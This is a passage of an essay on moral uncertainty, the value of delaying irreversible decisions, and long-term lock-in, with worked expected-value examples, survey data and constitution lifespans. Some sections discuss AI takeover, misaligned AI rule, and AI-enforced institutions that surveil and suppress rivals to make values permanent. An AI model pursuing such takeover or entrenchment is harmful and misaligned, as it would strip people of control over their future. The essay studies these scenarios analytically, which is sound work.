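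One of their examples is a foundation with $10 million to give away. Malaria nets would provide an extra year of healthy human life for every $100, or 100,000 years in all. The foundation could instead fund campaigns to get hens out of cages, which would help 3,800 hens for every $100. The head of the foundation is 99 per cent sure that helping hens has no moral value. She has a 1 per cent credence that helping one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. If that is right, the campaigns would do as much good as 3.8 million healthy years. Their expected value is 0.01 × 3.8 million = 38,000 healthy years, so she should buy the nets.

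Suppose she could find out for certain whether the hens matter. There is a 99 per cent chance that she would buy the nets anyway, in which case the information would make no difference, and a 1 per cent chance that she would switch and gain 3.7 million healthy years. The information is therefore worth 0.01 × 3.7 million = 37,000 healthy years. Providing that many with nets would cost $3.7 million, so she should be willing to pay up to that much for the answer, even though she is already 99 per cent sure of it.

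In practice nobody could give her certainty. Suppose she studies the philosophical literature instead, and the weight of argument favours the correct view 90 per cent of the time. The chance that it favours the hens is (0.01 × 0.9) + (0.99 × 0.1) = 10.8 per cent, and most of that is the chance that it favours them wrongly. If it does favour them, her credence should rise to 0.009 ÷ 0.108, or about 8.3 per cent, which is still low but enough to make the campaigns the better choice.

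| Reliability of the arguments | Her credence if they favour the hens | Most she should pay to learn what they favour |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | 8.3% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | 2.9% | $0.3 million |
| 70% | 2.3% | Nothing |

She should switch only if her credence rises above 100,000 ÷ 3.8 million, or about 2.6 per cent. If the arguments are less than about 73 per cent reliable, nothing she could read would raise it that far. Reading them would then be worth nothing to her, because information has value only if it could change the choice.

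With ten times the budget, the information would be worth ten times as much. This strengthens the case for waiting, because permanent decisions about conscious machines or star systems have enormous stakes. But the 73 per cent reliability threshold would not change, and information below it would still be worthless.

Even reliable information has no value if the people who receive it won't act on it, which is why people who favor making protections permanent early worry about selfish successors.

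### Learning and drift

Moral information is defined by what *should* change someone's mind, so war propaganda doesn't count, however many people it persuades. But people who wait will be exposed to propaganda and fashion as well as good arguments. If later opinion follows the arguments half the time, when it is 90 per cent reliable, and fashion the other half, when it has only a 50 per cent chance of being right, its overall reliability is (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 70 per cent. At that reliability, the value of the information to the foundation would fall from $2.3 million to nothing.

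A generation that leaves a decision to its successors has to accept what they conclude, whereas the head of the foundation can ignore opinions she doesn't trust. If she had to follow the 70 per cent reliable opinion, she would on average do less good than if she had bought the nets, by the equivalent of 3,800 healthy years.

People also disagree about which changes are drift. A question in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, on the EA Forum, contrasts two views of a great future. The first is that its values must be recognisably human, and that a world run by AI successors might seem empty even if they had reflected a great deal. The second is that it must be radically different from humanity today, including in its values. If such successors took over, people who hold the first view would call the change drift, while people who hold the second might call it learning, and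 each group could expect full reflection to prove it right.

### Why expected change has no direction

Someone who knows that good arguments will convince them of a claim tomorrow already has a reason to believe it today. So a well-calibrated person, who is right about 60 per cent of the claims they give 60 per cent credence, can't expect learning to raise or lower their credence on average.

The head of the foundation illustrates this. If the arguments are 90 per cent reliable, there is an 89.2 per cent chance that they will go against the hens and her credence will fall to 0.11 per cent. There is a 10.8 per cent chance that it will rise to 8.3 per cent. The average is

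(0.892 × 0.11) + (0.108 × 8.3) ≈ 1 per cent,

which is where she started. She should bet on a fall, but it would be a small one, and the unlikely rise would be large enough to balance it.

Many people predict that their descendants will care more about animals. If they think their descendants will have learned something, they should care more about animals now, but if they think the change will be mere fashion, it gives them no reason to change their minds. The prediction doesn't show that waiting is worthwhile in either case. Waiting is useful when people don't yet know what they will learn and it could change their decision.

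Real people aren't perfectly calibrated. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest estimating how much we will learn from how often study has changed our views in the past. They record an objection from the philosopher Christian Tarsney that such changes may be evidence of overconfidence. Someone who has gone from near-certainty in one theory to near-certainty in another, and back again, has changed their mind a great deal without obviously learning anything. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord agree that people often overreact to new arguments, but reply that overconfidence, self-interest and conformity also stop people from changing their minds when they should, so a record of past changes could understate what there is to learn.

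### Uncertain future preferences

Preferences don't follow the same rule. Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti predicted that demand for wilderness would grow, without concluding that visitors at the time undervalued Hells Canyon. Economists usually treat what people want as a fact about them, not as a belief that could be mistaken. They can therefore expect preferences to move in a particular direction and value each period's benefits by what people want at the time. *Uncertain future preferences and conservation* belongs to a branch of environmental economics about what to preserve for people whose tastes nobody yet knows.

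Uncertainty about tastes can be a reason to wait even if there is nothing to learn about morality. Suppose a dam would be worth 12 to the next generation, while an untouched canyon would be worth either 5 or 15, with equal probability. The canyon's expected value is 10, so the dam is the better choice if the decision must be made now. But waiting lets the next generation build the dam if it cares little for the canyon and keep the canyon if it cares a lot. Its expected benefit is (0.5 × 12) + (0.5 × 15) = 13.5.

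The question is harder if today's choice shapes later tastes. Children who grow up beside a reservoir may come to prefer it to a canyon they have never seen, and if only preferences count, they have lost nothing. But a generation that grew up relying on miserable machines might be content with them, and the machines would still be miserable. Anyone who thinks this would be wrong regardless of what people came to prefer can't treat the question as one about future tastes.

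### Whether reflection leads to agreement

If careful thought reliably led people to moral truth, we might expect those who do the most of it to be moving towards agreement. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports two surveys of professional philosophers. The 2009 survey covered 931 people in 99 leading departments. The 2020 survey went to a much wider group, and 1,785 people completed it, including 648 from departments comparable to those in the first. The table also shows the answers of people who took part both times.

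| View accepted or favoured | Comparable departments, 2009 | Comparable departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Moral realism (there are moral facts) | 56.4% | 59.9% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| Moral anti-realism (there are none) | 27.7% | 25.8% | 30.6% | 27.6% |
| Consequentialism (results decide what is right) | 23.6% | 21.3% | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| Deontology (duties and rights also matter in themselves) | 25.9% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 20.8% |
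| Virtue ethics (good character comes first) | 18.2% | 18.2% | 16.0% | 18.7% |

None of the three theories gained support in the comparable departments. Some of the decline may be because the second survey made it easier to choose several answers, and the table leaves out people who did. Bourget and Chalmers say the results fit the common impression that philosophers seldom change their views, though totals like these would not show changes that cancelled out.

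In the full 2020 survey, 37 per cent of those who answered favoured virtue ethics, the most popular of the three theories. That figure includes people who also favoured another theory. If only one of the three is right, at least 63 per cent of those who answered did not favour it.

Philosophers agree more about particular practices than about moral theories. About 82 per cent of those surveyed thought abortion in the first three months permissible in ordinary cases, and 75 per cent thought capital punishment impermissible. This is encouraging, because a government can decide whether to ban a practice without a complete moral theory. But these philosophers share a profession and most work in English-speaking countries, so they could agree for reasons unrelated to whether their opinions are true. They were also almost evenly divided on eating meat, which 48 per cent thought permissible and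 45 per cent impermissible.

The survey also asked whether to divert a runaway trolley that will kill five people onto a track where it will kill one, and whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop such a trolley. Excluding philosophers who gave some other answer, 89.2 per cent would divert the trolley when the two questions came in one order and 77.5 per cent when they came in the other. That difference of 11.7 points is larger than the change over eleven years in the comparable departments, where the share who would divert the trolley fell by only two points.

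But eleven years is a short time, and the moral views of whole societies have changed much more over longer periods. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord list slavery, the subjection of women and the persecution of gay people among the wrongs that earlier moral views helped to sustain. They credit philosophers with some of the change, citing John Stuart Mill's influence on the campaign for women's votes. However, good arguments can take a long time to have any effect. Jeremy Bentham wrote an argument against punishing sex between men in about 1785, but it wasn't published until 1978. England and Wales had begun to repeal their laws against it in 1967.

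Societies also go backwards. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and it did not end for good until 1848. A more general difficulty with reading history as moral learning is that we judge past changes by the values they left us with. If the changes had gone the other way, we might have called that progress too. The end of slavery is less open to this doubt than most cases, because enslaved people objected at the time and many slaveholders already claimed to believe in liberty. It is harder to say whether a society has learned something when it changes its mind about the value of tradition, for example.

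### Whether AI would speed learning up

Past rates of moral change may be a poor guide to future ones if AI does much of people's moral thinking. Hundreds of millions of people already consult AI on matters such as their political opinions and how to treat others, according to the introduction to the podcast interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord guess that humanity spends less than 0.05 per cent of its income on directly asking what we ought to do, so there is plenty of room to do more. AI could make that work far cheaper, but many arguments are of little use if they all contain the same mistake. Suppose eleven advisers are each right 60 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority view will be right about 75 per cent of the time, which is just reliable enough to be worth something to the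 foundation. Eleven identical copies of one adviser will be right only 60 per cent of the time, which is not reliable enough to be worth anything to it.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could make people's mistakes less independent. Chatbots learn from what people write, people learn from chatbots, and developers train new chatbots on what those people write next. People can then hear their own beliefs repeated by a chatbot and mistake them for new evidence.

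In their mathematical model, a group of users and one AI system estimate the same unknown number. Each user makes noisy measurements, and the system pools the users' beliefs and reports the result. The users treat its report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own views. Suppose there are 100 users, the system gives each user's stated confidence a tenth of its full weight, and the users discount the system's confidence in the same way. If each user starts with one unit of confidence, the system has 100 × 0.1 = 10 units, and each user gets back 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit, as much as they started with.

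With *n* users, the strength of the echo is *n*λ₁λ₂, where λ₁ is the weight the system gives to each user and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the system. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will find the truth if this product is 1 or less. If it is more than 1, the echo grows faster than new measurements can correct it, and the probability of settling on the truth is zero. The result depends on users not realising that the system has learned from them. If they did realise, they could discount what they had already counted. It is also unclear what would correspond to a measurement in ethics.

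They then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion from an online debate forum. Another copy played a trusted expert but only summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for the young, the group ended up clustered near one extreme. The simulation shows how language models behave when told to trust an authority, and people may be more stubborn.

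Their evidence from real users, which they call preliminary, comes from about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured how varied users' ideas about morality, politics and religion were, and checked whether the trend changed suddenly when a new version of a model replaced an old one. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three replacements they could study. But over the whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six estimates pointed towards less variety, though only two were statistically significant.

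Even a clear loss of variety in moral opinions would not show that people were getting worse at ethics. Opinions would also become less varied if everyone came to see that slavery was wrong. The danger is that once everyone relies on the same source, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

### What realists, anti-realists and sceptics should expect

Moral realists think there is a moral truth to find, but it doesn't follow that people will find it. Most of the philosophers surveyed were realists, and they could not all have been right about what the moral truth is. A realist therefore needs another reason to expect learning, such as the greater agreement about particular practices or how little effort people have made so far.

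People would also have to act on what they learned. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, consider whether society might reach a near-best future even though very few possible futures are that good. They point out that hardly any ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. People might aim for the best future in the same way if enough of them came to hold the right moral view and cared about acting on it. The difficulty for realists is that the right view might be so alien that people who discovered it would not want to follow it.

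Anti-realists can also expect to learn. They may find that two of their values conflict, or that they would abandon one if they understood its consequences. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if there is no moral truth for people to converge on, those who start with different values are unlikely to end up with the same ones. For an anti-realist, then, it matters a great deal who does the reflecting, because a stranger's conclusions may not be a good guide to what you would want on reflection, even if your own future conclusions are.

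Moorhouse and MacAskill see more hope in partial agreement combined with trade, in which even a minority who want to do what is right could bargain for much of what they care about. Waiting would still be valuable then, because it would give people time to find out what they want and make deals. But some groups might gain more by threatening to do things that others find terrible, which could cancel or outweigh the benefits of trade.

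Sceptics about moral progress expect later people to be no better at ethics than we are. They can still expect people to learn more facts, so they have a reason to wait for research on whether machines suffer. They have much less reason to wait when the facts are clear and the dispute is purely moral. In the model of the ban, with a credence of 0.6 that it was right, waiting was never better than a permanent ban if later people judged correctly 75 per cent of the time or less. A sceptic who expected them to judge correctly no more than 60 per cent of the time should act on present beliefs, whether or not those favour the ban.

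### What would change the estimate

Agreement is better evidence of learning when people reach it separately. If groups from different moral traditions started with very different views and, without copying one another, reached the same conclusion, one that none of them had held before, we should expect to learn more by waiting. The evidence would be stronger still if the conclusion went against their own interests and stayed the same when the questions were asked in a different order.

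We could also test calibration by having people write down their current moral credences and how much they expect them to change, then comparing these with what they believe ten years later. If nearly everyone had moved in the same direction, that would suggest either that they had been ignoring reasons they already had or that their values had drifted. If they kept changing their minds and changing them back, we should expect less from further reflection.

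For AI, Qiu and colleagues propose randomised experiments, perhaps using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Researchers could assign people to different AI systems and track changes in their moral views. If each group moved towards the opinions of its own system, the systems would probably be influencing people more than helping them learn. If all the groups moved the same way, the result would be harder to interpret, because developers train many systems on similar data. Researchers would then need a comparison group that thought about the same questions for just as long without using AI.

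## Whether losses and commitments would really be permanent

Someone who expects little moral learning has less reason to wait, but that doesn't by itself give them a reason to hurry. The case for urgency also requires that a bad outcome could last, since otherwise later people could end it, and that a protection adopted now could last, since otherwise it may be gone before anyone needs it.

Suppose companies are about to mass-produce miserable conscious machines. If their industry would collapse within fifty years whatever anyone did, a ban would prevent fifty years of misery but wouldn't affect the rest of the future. If the industry could last for ever and the ban would collapse within fifty years, the ban would only delay the industry.

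The same mechanisms affect whether losses and commitments would be permanent. If AI police could enforce the ban for a million years, they could also guard the factories for that long. Anyone who thinks tyranny could be permanent but good laws always decay, or the reverse, has to explain the difference.

### From AGI to a stable institution

The argument that AI could make things permanent was informal for some time. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, admitted in *Weak point in most important century lock in* that his main discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. *AGI and Lock-In* provided one in October 2022, with an argument in three steps.

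The first is to preserve a detailed specification of some values. A written text does this badly because it contains little of what its writers would have thought about cases they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest preserving a whole mind, either a digital emulation of a human brain or a newly designed AI, which people could consult about each new case. Computers can repair small errors in stored data by comparing copies. If a computer stores each digit three times, and each copy has a one in a thousand chance of corruption between checks, the chance that at least two of the three are corrupted is only about three in a million. With further copies on other continents, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate destruction could erase the specification.

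This step assumes that the preserved mind would give mostly clear answers. It also preserves the founders' mistakes as faithfully as their wisdom.

The second step is to build an institution that keeps pursuing those values. This requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had solved it, but they thought AI could eventually be more dependable than human officials, who also want survival, status and sex. Developers could test an AI system in thousands of simulated crises and perhaps read its thoughts.

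If alignment fails, they think the likely result is rule by misaligned AI rather than a return to ordinary politics. A terrible outcome could therefore still last without alignment, even though no AI system could be trusted to uphold a protection.

Even an aligned system has to keep learning about the world, and learning might shift its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that, for each important decision, the institution could restart an untouched copy of the original system, or brief several copies differently and have them debate. They also suggest that it could reset systems that do routine work to a tested state at regular intervals, or put a question to many systems with different histories and follow the majority.

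A majority vote removes random drift, but it can't remove a mistake that every copy shares. In the earlier case, where a faulty argument leads a civilisation to produce the wrong kind of matter, every copy might find the argument convincing. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could build a filter to catch all such arguments. The civilisation could fix one exact design of pleasure-producing matter as its goal, but the design might be poor, and another bad argument might mislead the system about how to produce more of it. Finnveden broadly agreed, but replied that a civilisation could make its thinking more reliable by repeating it under different conditions and having many people and AI systems review it, though how often it would reach the right answer remains an open question.

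The concepts in a permanent instruction can also shift. A system with a fixed instruction to protect all persons might learn something that changes what it counts as a person. It could then protect beings its founders had overlooked, or stop protecting beings they had meant to include.

The claim that almost any values could be preserved also has an exception. If careful philosophy led everyone to similar conclusions, only institutions that refused to do some of that philosophy could keep values very different from those conclusions.

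The third step is to prevent disruption. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution begins with uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. Natural disasters would be a minor threat, because those that endanger civilisation mainly do so by filling the air with dust and dimming the Sun for a few years, and AI systems with other sources of energy could keep running. Loyal AI systems could outnumber all potential opponents and watch them closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution or leaving for space. The remaining threats are hostile aliens, some unexpected cosmic event and the eventual exhaustion of usable energy.

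If we assume the dominance, the rest of this step is fairly convincing. But that is a big assumption, and maintaining the dominance would require surveillance, which Hanson and others fear from any central authority.

### How change might stop

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a Forethought essay from August 2025, MacAskill argues that commitments could become permanent without a single dominant institution. One country could make its constitution permanent by having AI enforce it, which would matter forever if the country later came to dominate the world or kept a secure share of it. Two rivals could bind themselves to a treaty if each could verify that all the other's military and police AIs would obey it.

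He accepts that civilisation has changed constantly so far, but compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles. Society could also settle, through developments that give people more control over the future and developments that remove the shocks that have upset such control in the past. The table applies his mechanisms to a harm and to a protection.

| Mechanism | How it could make a harm last | How it could make a protection last |
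|---|---|---|
| AI enforcement | Soldiers and police never refuse a cruel order | Nobody can bribe officials to ignore a ban |
| Very long lives | A tyrant never dies | A rule's founders remain to defend it |
| Design of new minds | Rulers create subjects who approve of them | Developers create minds that hate cruelty |
| Self-modification | Zealots make their own beliefs unshakeable | Leaders make their concern for others unshakeable |
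| Technological maturity | No invention arrives to upset the regime | No invention arrives to create a loophole |
| Concentrated power | No rival can overthrow the regime | No rival can break the rule |
| Easy defence | Outsiders can't rescue the victims | Outsiders can't conquer a humane society |

Some of these need very little force. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to copy his own mind, he could have filled the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. A ruler who designed the population wouldn't have to watch it, because nobody would want to rebel. *What is lock in* cites a similar category from Ord, the "desired dystopia", whose inhabitants want the world they have although it falls far short of what they could have achieved.

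The design of new minds could also stop moral learning, even without a tyrant. If moral progress happens partly because each generation grows up with somewhat different values from the last, well-meaning parents and developers might end it by choosing their successors' values.

If star systems are easy to defend, harms would be easier to make permanent than protections meant for everyone. MacAskill thinks star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. *Beyond Existential Risk* explains that they are very far apart, that attackers would struggle to hit precise targets across light years, and that defenders could hide behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. A humane society would then be safe in its own territory, but it couldn't enforce a ban on torture anywhere else. A protection meant for everyone would have to be in force before the settlers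 left. They could leave soon after AGI arrives, since MacAskill estimates that sending small craft to every star system in the galaxy would take only as much energy as the Sun puts out in minutes or hours.

People would still have to choose to use these mechanisms. Finnveden and colleagues concede that almost nobody might choose to create an institution whose goal they could never revise. MacAskill is less reassured, because rulers have often tried to stamp out rival beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Decent people would also be tempted to use these mechanisms, since leaving the future open means accepting some risk that fascists will one day take over.

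Permanence would not always take much effort, either. Finnveden and colleagues think values might stabilise by default if people stopped ageing, technological progress had ended, anyone could easily align AI with any goal, and an AI system's goals made no difference to how well it could gain power.

### The wash-out objection

Many people who care about the distant future doubt that they can predictably affect it except by preventing extinction. They expect the effects of wars, dictatorships and reforms to fade over millions of years, however enormous they seem at the time. They see extinction as an exception because it can't be reversed.

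MacAskill replies that extinction may be less of an exception than it looks. If humans died out and most other mammals didn't, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at about 50 per cent. If both chances are one-half, this region would stay empty in only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent of cases. If the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing human extinction is then worth about 75 per cent less than it seems. Someone who thinks it is worth more has to believe that our civilisation would be better than theirs, which is a judgement about the quality of the distant future. These chances are guesses about events nobody has observed, so the 75 per cent deserves little weight, but the need for that judgement doesn't depend on the exact figure.

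AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own, so an AI takeover would not leave the distant future empty either. Calling that future worse requires comparing two kinds of civilisation. MacAskill sees no good reason to accept this comparison but refuse to compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

To answer the objection fully, he needs effects that meet three conditions: history could easily have gone without them, they last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and they predictably make the future better or worse. His mechanisms mainly support the second condition. The third is often harder to establish. A permanent ban on torture would be a reasonably clear improvement, but it is much less clear whether auctioning the stars would turn out better than sharing them equally.

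In *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, January 2026), MacAskill and Assadi discuss Bostrom's "Maxipok", the rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. They argue that the wash-out objection can't support this rule, because if only extinction has lasting effects, altruists should aim at the survival of civilisation descended from humans, and an AI takeover would not end that civilisation.

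They imagine a world in which terrorists could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0, but it would also fix in place a degree of authoritarian control that made civilisation 5 per cent worse at every later time. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if people avoid it. The change in expected value is

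(*P*(new) − *P*(old)) × *K*(old) + *P*(new) × (*K*(new) − *K*(old)).

With *K*(old) set at 1, this is (1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04. The government would do more harm than good, even though it is the right choice under Maxipok.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on how long the authoritarian control lasts. If the control faded away, the loss would be 5 per cent of the future's value up to that point, not 5 per cent of all of it. The government would then be worth having as long as the control ended before a fifth of the future's value had passed. Two people could therefore agree on every other figure and still vote differently because they disagree about whether such effects wash out.

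### Whether most lock-ins would be catastrophic

Bostrom's rule would still be a good guide if nearly every possible future were either excellent or almost worthless. A lock-in would then be a catastrophe or would hardly matter. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to think that possible futures are divided this way.

Perhaps any society that is good enough will keep improving until it is close to the best. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing arguments that could change his mind.

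There may be a limit to how good a future can be, and most surviving societies may come close to it, but there seems to be no limit to how bad a future can be. Ten times as many beings in agony is plausibly about ten times as bad. Some of the worst lock-ins could therefore be far worse than others, and making one of them smaller would be worth a great deal.

The third reason is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than the usual ones, so a society that missed it would achieve almost nothing by comparison. Forethought treats this as an open question, but replies that different groups may control different parts of space, in which case the value of the future would depend on how much space the best of them controlled.

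The strength of this reply depends on the number of groups. Suppose the best possible future is worth 1, and each group is equally likely to make the best use of its share or to produce nothing. If one group controls everything, the future is worth either 0 or 1. With two equal groups that decide independently, there is a 50 per cent chance that it is worth 0.5. With a hundred, it will almost certainly be worth between 0.35 and 0.65. Nearly all the futures in which people survive would then be about equally good, and preventing extinction before the groups went their separate ways would again look most important. A decision that affected all the groups, such as a rule that every settler had to accept before leaving, would be an exception.

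Defenders of Bostrom's rule could make a weaker claim, that *most* lock-ins leading away from the best futures would leave us with less than a tenth of the value we could have had. This is more plausible, and if true it would make permanent commitments more dangerous, since a mistaken one would usually be a catastrophe. But it applies to some commitments much better than others. A permanent and complete plan for using the galaxies could easily lose nine-tenths of their value, while it is hard to see how a permanent rule against torture could lose that much. Advocates of early protection therefore have another reason to keep their rules narrow.

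### How long constitutions have lasted

National constitutions are some of the best evidence of how long formal commitments last, because their makers usually intend them to endure and there have been hundreds of them. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, counted 792 new constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. Of these, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been formally suspended and 192 were still in force. They estimated that more than half of constitutions last less than twenty years.

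Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton later found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years, the term after which Thomas Jefferson thought they should expire. Another version of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* gives a mean of 17 years. Lifespans vary widely by region. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones found that 95 constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada had lasted a mean of 43 years.

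Replacing a constitution does not always end what it protected. Elkins and colleagues count a change as an amendment if its makers follow the existing amendment procedure, and as a replacement if they ignore it. An old constitution can therefore survive in name while its contents change, as in South Korea, which has thoroughly rewritten its constitution by amendment. By Elkins and colleagues' account, the Dominican Republic had 29 constitutions from 1844 onwards but remained authoritarian almost throughout, so power stayed concentrated even as written commitments were replaced.

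Elkins and colleagues begin their explanation of why constitutions die with ambitious leaders. In 1937 Brazil's constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election the following year, so he declared it void and issued another. Courts can enforce a private contract, but no outside body enforces a constitution, so it holds only if enough citizens or members of the elite expect one another to resist a leader who breaks it. A written text helps by giving them a shared definition of a violation. Wars and other crises make violations more tempting. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last longer when the public helped make them and when they are fairly easy to amend. The finding about amendment supports those who prefer revisable commitments.

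These lifespans may be a poor guide to how long institutions run by AI would last. If every armed machine in a country obeyed the constitution, citizens would no longer need to coordinate to enforce it, and a leader like Vargas would have nobody to carry out his orders. A dominant state would face no foreign wars. A preserved copy of the founders' AI could settle disputes about what the constitution means, which MacAskill compares to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

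But a protection adopted now has to survive until such machines exist, so the record of human institutions is relevant for that period. If half of constitutions last no more than nineteen years and the risk is the same every year, the chance of surviving is 69 per cent for ten years, 48 per cent for twenty and 33 per cent for thirty. These figures give only a rough idea of the difficulty, because the risk actually varies with a constitution's age, as Elkins charts in *Are constitutions like marriage*, and a single ban may be more or less durable than a whole constitution.

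The new system must also include the protection. If AI enforcement arrives in twenty years, and its builders have an even chance of including the ban, the ban has about a 24 per cent chance of becoming permanent. A bad regime doesn't have to last until then, because it can begin on the day the technology arrives. The same mechanisms could preserve both, but they favour whoever is in power when people first use them. Influencing who holds power then could do more for a protection than improving its text.

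MacAskill gives a hopeful example of lasting influence. The founders of the United States could not bind the distant future, yet many of their values have survived in recognisable form for over 250 years. If the United States led the way to superintelligence and built those values into AI-enforced institutions, the founders would have influenced the future for an extremely long time. He presents this as a possibility, and a country that has kept the same constitution since 1789 is unusual.

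### Estimates of how likely lock-in is

Published estimates exist, but they measure different things.

| Estimate | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An AGI-based institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to: "more likely than not" | October 2022 | The argument of Finnveden and colleagues |
| AGI by 2045: 77 per cent; by 2100: 90 per cent | 2025 | The forecasting site Metaculus, cited by Forethought |
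| Events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the future's value | August 2025 | MacAskill's judgement |
| Lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction | January 2026 | MacAskill and Assadi's judgement |

The first is about what would be feasible, and the second is only about AGI, under one definition. The last gives no figure, so a reader who thinks extinction is very unlikely learns almost nothing from it.

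MacAskill's "third" is the share of the variance in the future's value that would be lost this century, not a one-in-three chance of lock-in. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 1, with equal chances, so that its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A third of this would be lost if the century had a one-in-three chance of settling the matter completely and otherwise changed nothing. The same share would be lost if events were certain to move the odds to about 79 to 21 in one direction or the other. The variance would then be 0.79 × 0.21, or about 0.17, but nothing would have been settled.

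He gives no numerical probabilities for concentrated power. He thinks explosive technological and industrial growth after AGI is "more likely than not", and he thinks it "fairly likely" that an intelligence explosion would concentrate power and "fairly likely" that some people would try to control the future once they could. If we read each phrase as 55 per cent and multiply by the 90 per cent chance of AGI this century, we get 0.9 × 0.55³, or about 15 per cent. If we read each as 80 per cent, we get about 46 per cent. These figures estimate only the chance that someone tries to control the future by this route. The attempt might fail, the steps are not independent, and space settlement could fix the future without anyone intending it.

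None of these judgements has a track record, and they come from people who were already arguing that the subject deserves more attention. They still make it unreasonable to dismiss lock-in as science fiction. But they are not estimates of 1 − *q*, the earlier model's term for the chance that a decision never reaches good deciders, because some lock-ins would be good and people can lose the chance to ban something without any lock-in. A government choosing between a permanent ban and delay also has to ask how much the ban would reduce the chance of a bad lock-in. The reduction might be one percentage point whether that chance is 15 or 46 per cent.

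## Weighing moral theories by their probability

A government could work out how much people will learn and how long a ban would last, and still not know whether to put suffering first. Suppose it has a credence of 0.6 in the suffering-first view and 0.4 in total utilitarianism, and must choose one of three irreversible policies on conscious machines. A full ban would forbid all such machines, a narrow ban would forbid only those that would be miserable, and no ban would let developers build any of them.

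Choiceworthiness is how strongly a given theory favours an option. The numbers in the table are invented, with each theory's worst policy set at 0 and its best at 100. The narrow ban scores below 100 on the suffering-first view because a few miserable machines would still be built, and on the utilitarian view because cautious developers would also build fewer happy machines.

| Policy | Suffering-first view (credence 0.6) | Total utilitarianism (credence 0.4) |
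|---|---:|---:|
| Full ban | 100 | 0 |
| Narrow ban | 80 | 90 |
| No ban | 0 | 100 |

### Following the most probable theory

The simplest rule is to act on the theory one finds most probable, which here means a full ban. Newberry and Ord (2021) point out in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that this rule is easy to apply and does not require comparing one theory's scores with another's.

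But the answer depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the government notices that the suffering-first view comes in two versions, which agree about conscious machines and differ only in some rare cases. If the government gives each version a credence of 0.3, total utilitarianism becomes the most probable theory, and the rule recommends no ban. It would then make the opposite policy permanent without having learned anything about machines.

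The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman reply that two theories count as one only if we are certain we will never face a choice on which they differ. *Moral Uncertainty* describes a case in which this makes things worse. Someone has a credence of 2 per cent in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 versions of the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The versions differ slightly on how much more. She would have to follow utilitarianism even when it conflicted with all 98 versions, which have a combined credence of 98 per cent.

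She could instead choose the option most likely to be right, found by adding up the credences of the theories that recommend each one. The government would then choose the full ban however it counted the versions. But this rule still ignores how much is at stake. It can never select the narrow ban, because neither theory ranks it first, though both rank it near the top. The doctor Jill was right to prescribe a drug she knew was not the best, and the same reasoning seems to apply here. Both rules would also let a credence of 0.51 on the day of the decision settle a permanent question.

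### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

A rule that takes stakes into account multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory and adds up the results. If both columns of the table are on the same scale, the expected choiceworthiness of each policy is

- full ban: (0.6 × 100) + (0.4 × 0) = 60;
- narrow ban: (0.6 × 80) + (0.4 × 90) = 84;
- no ban: (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40.

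The government should choose the narrow ban.

This is the standard rule for uncertainty about facts, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that it should also apply to moral uncertainty. They imagine someone who is sure that she ought not to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt needed different rules, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

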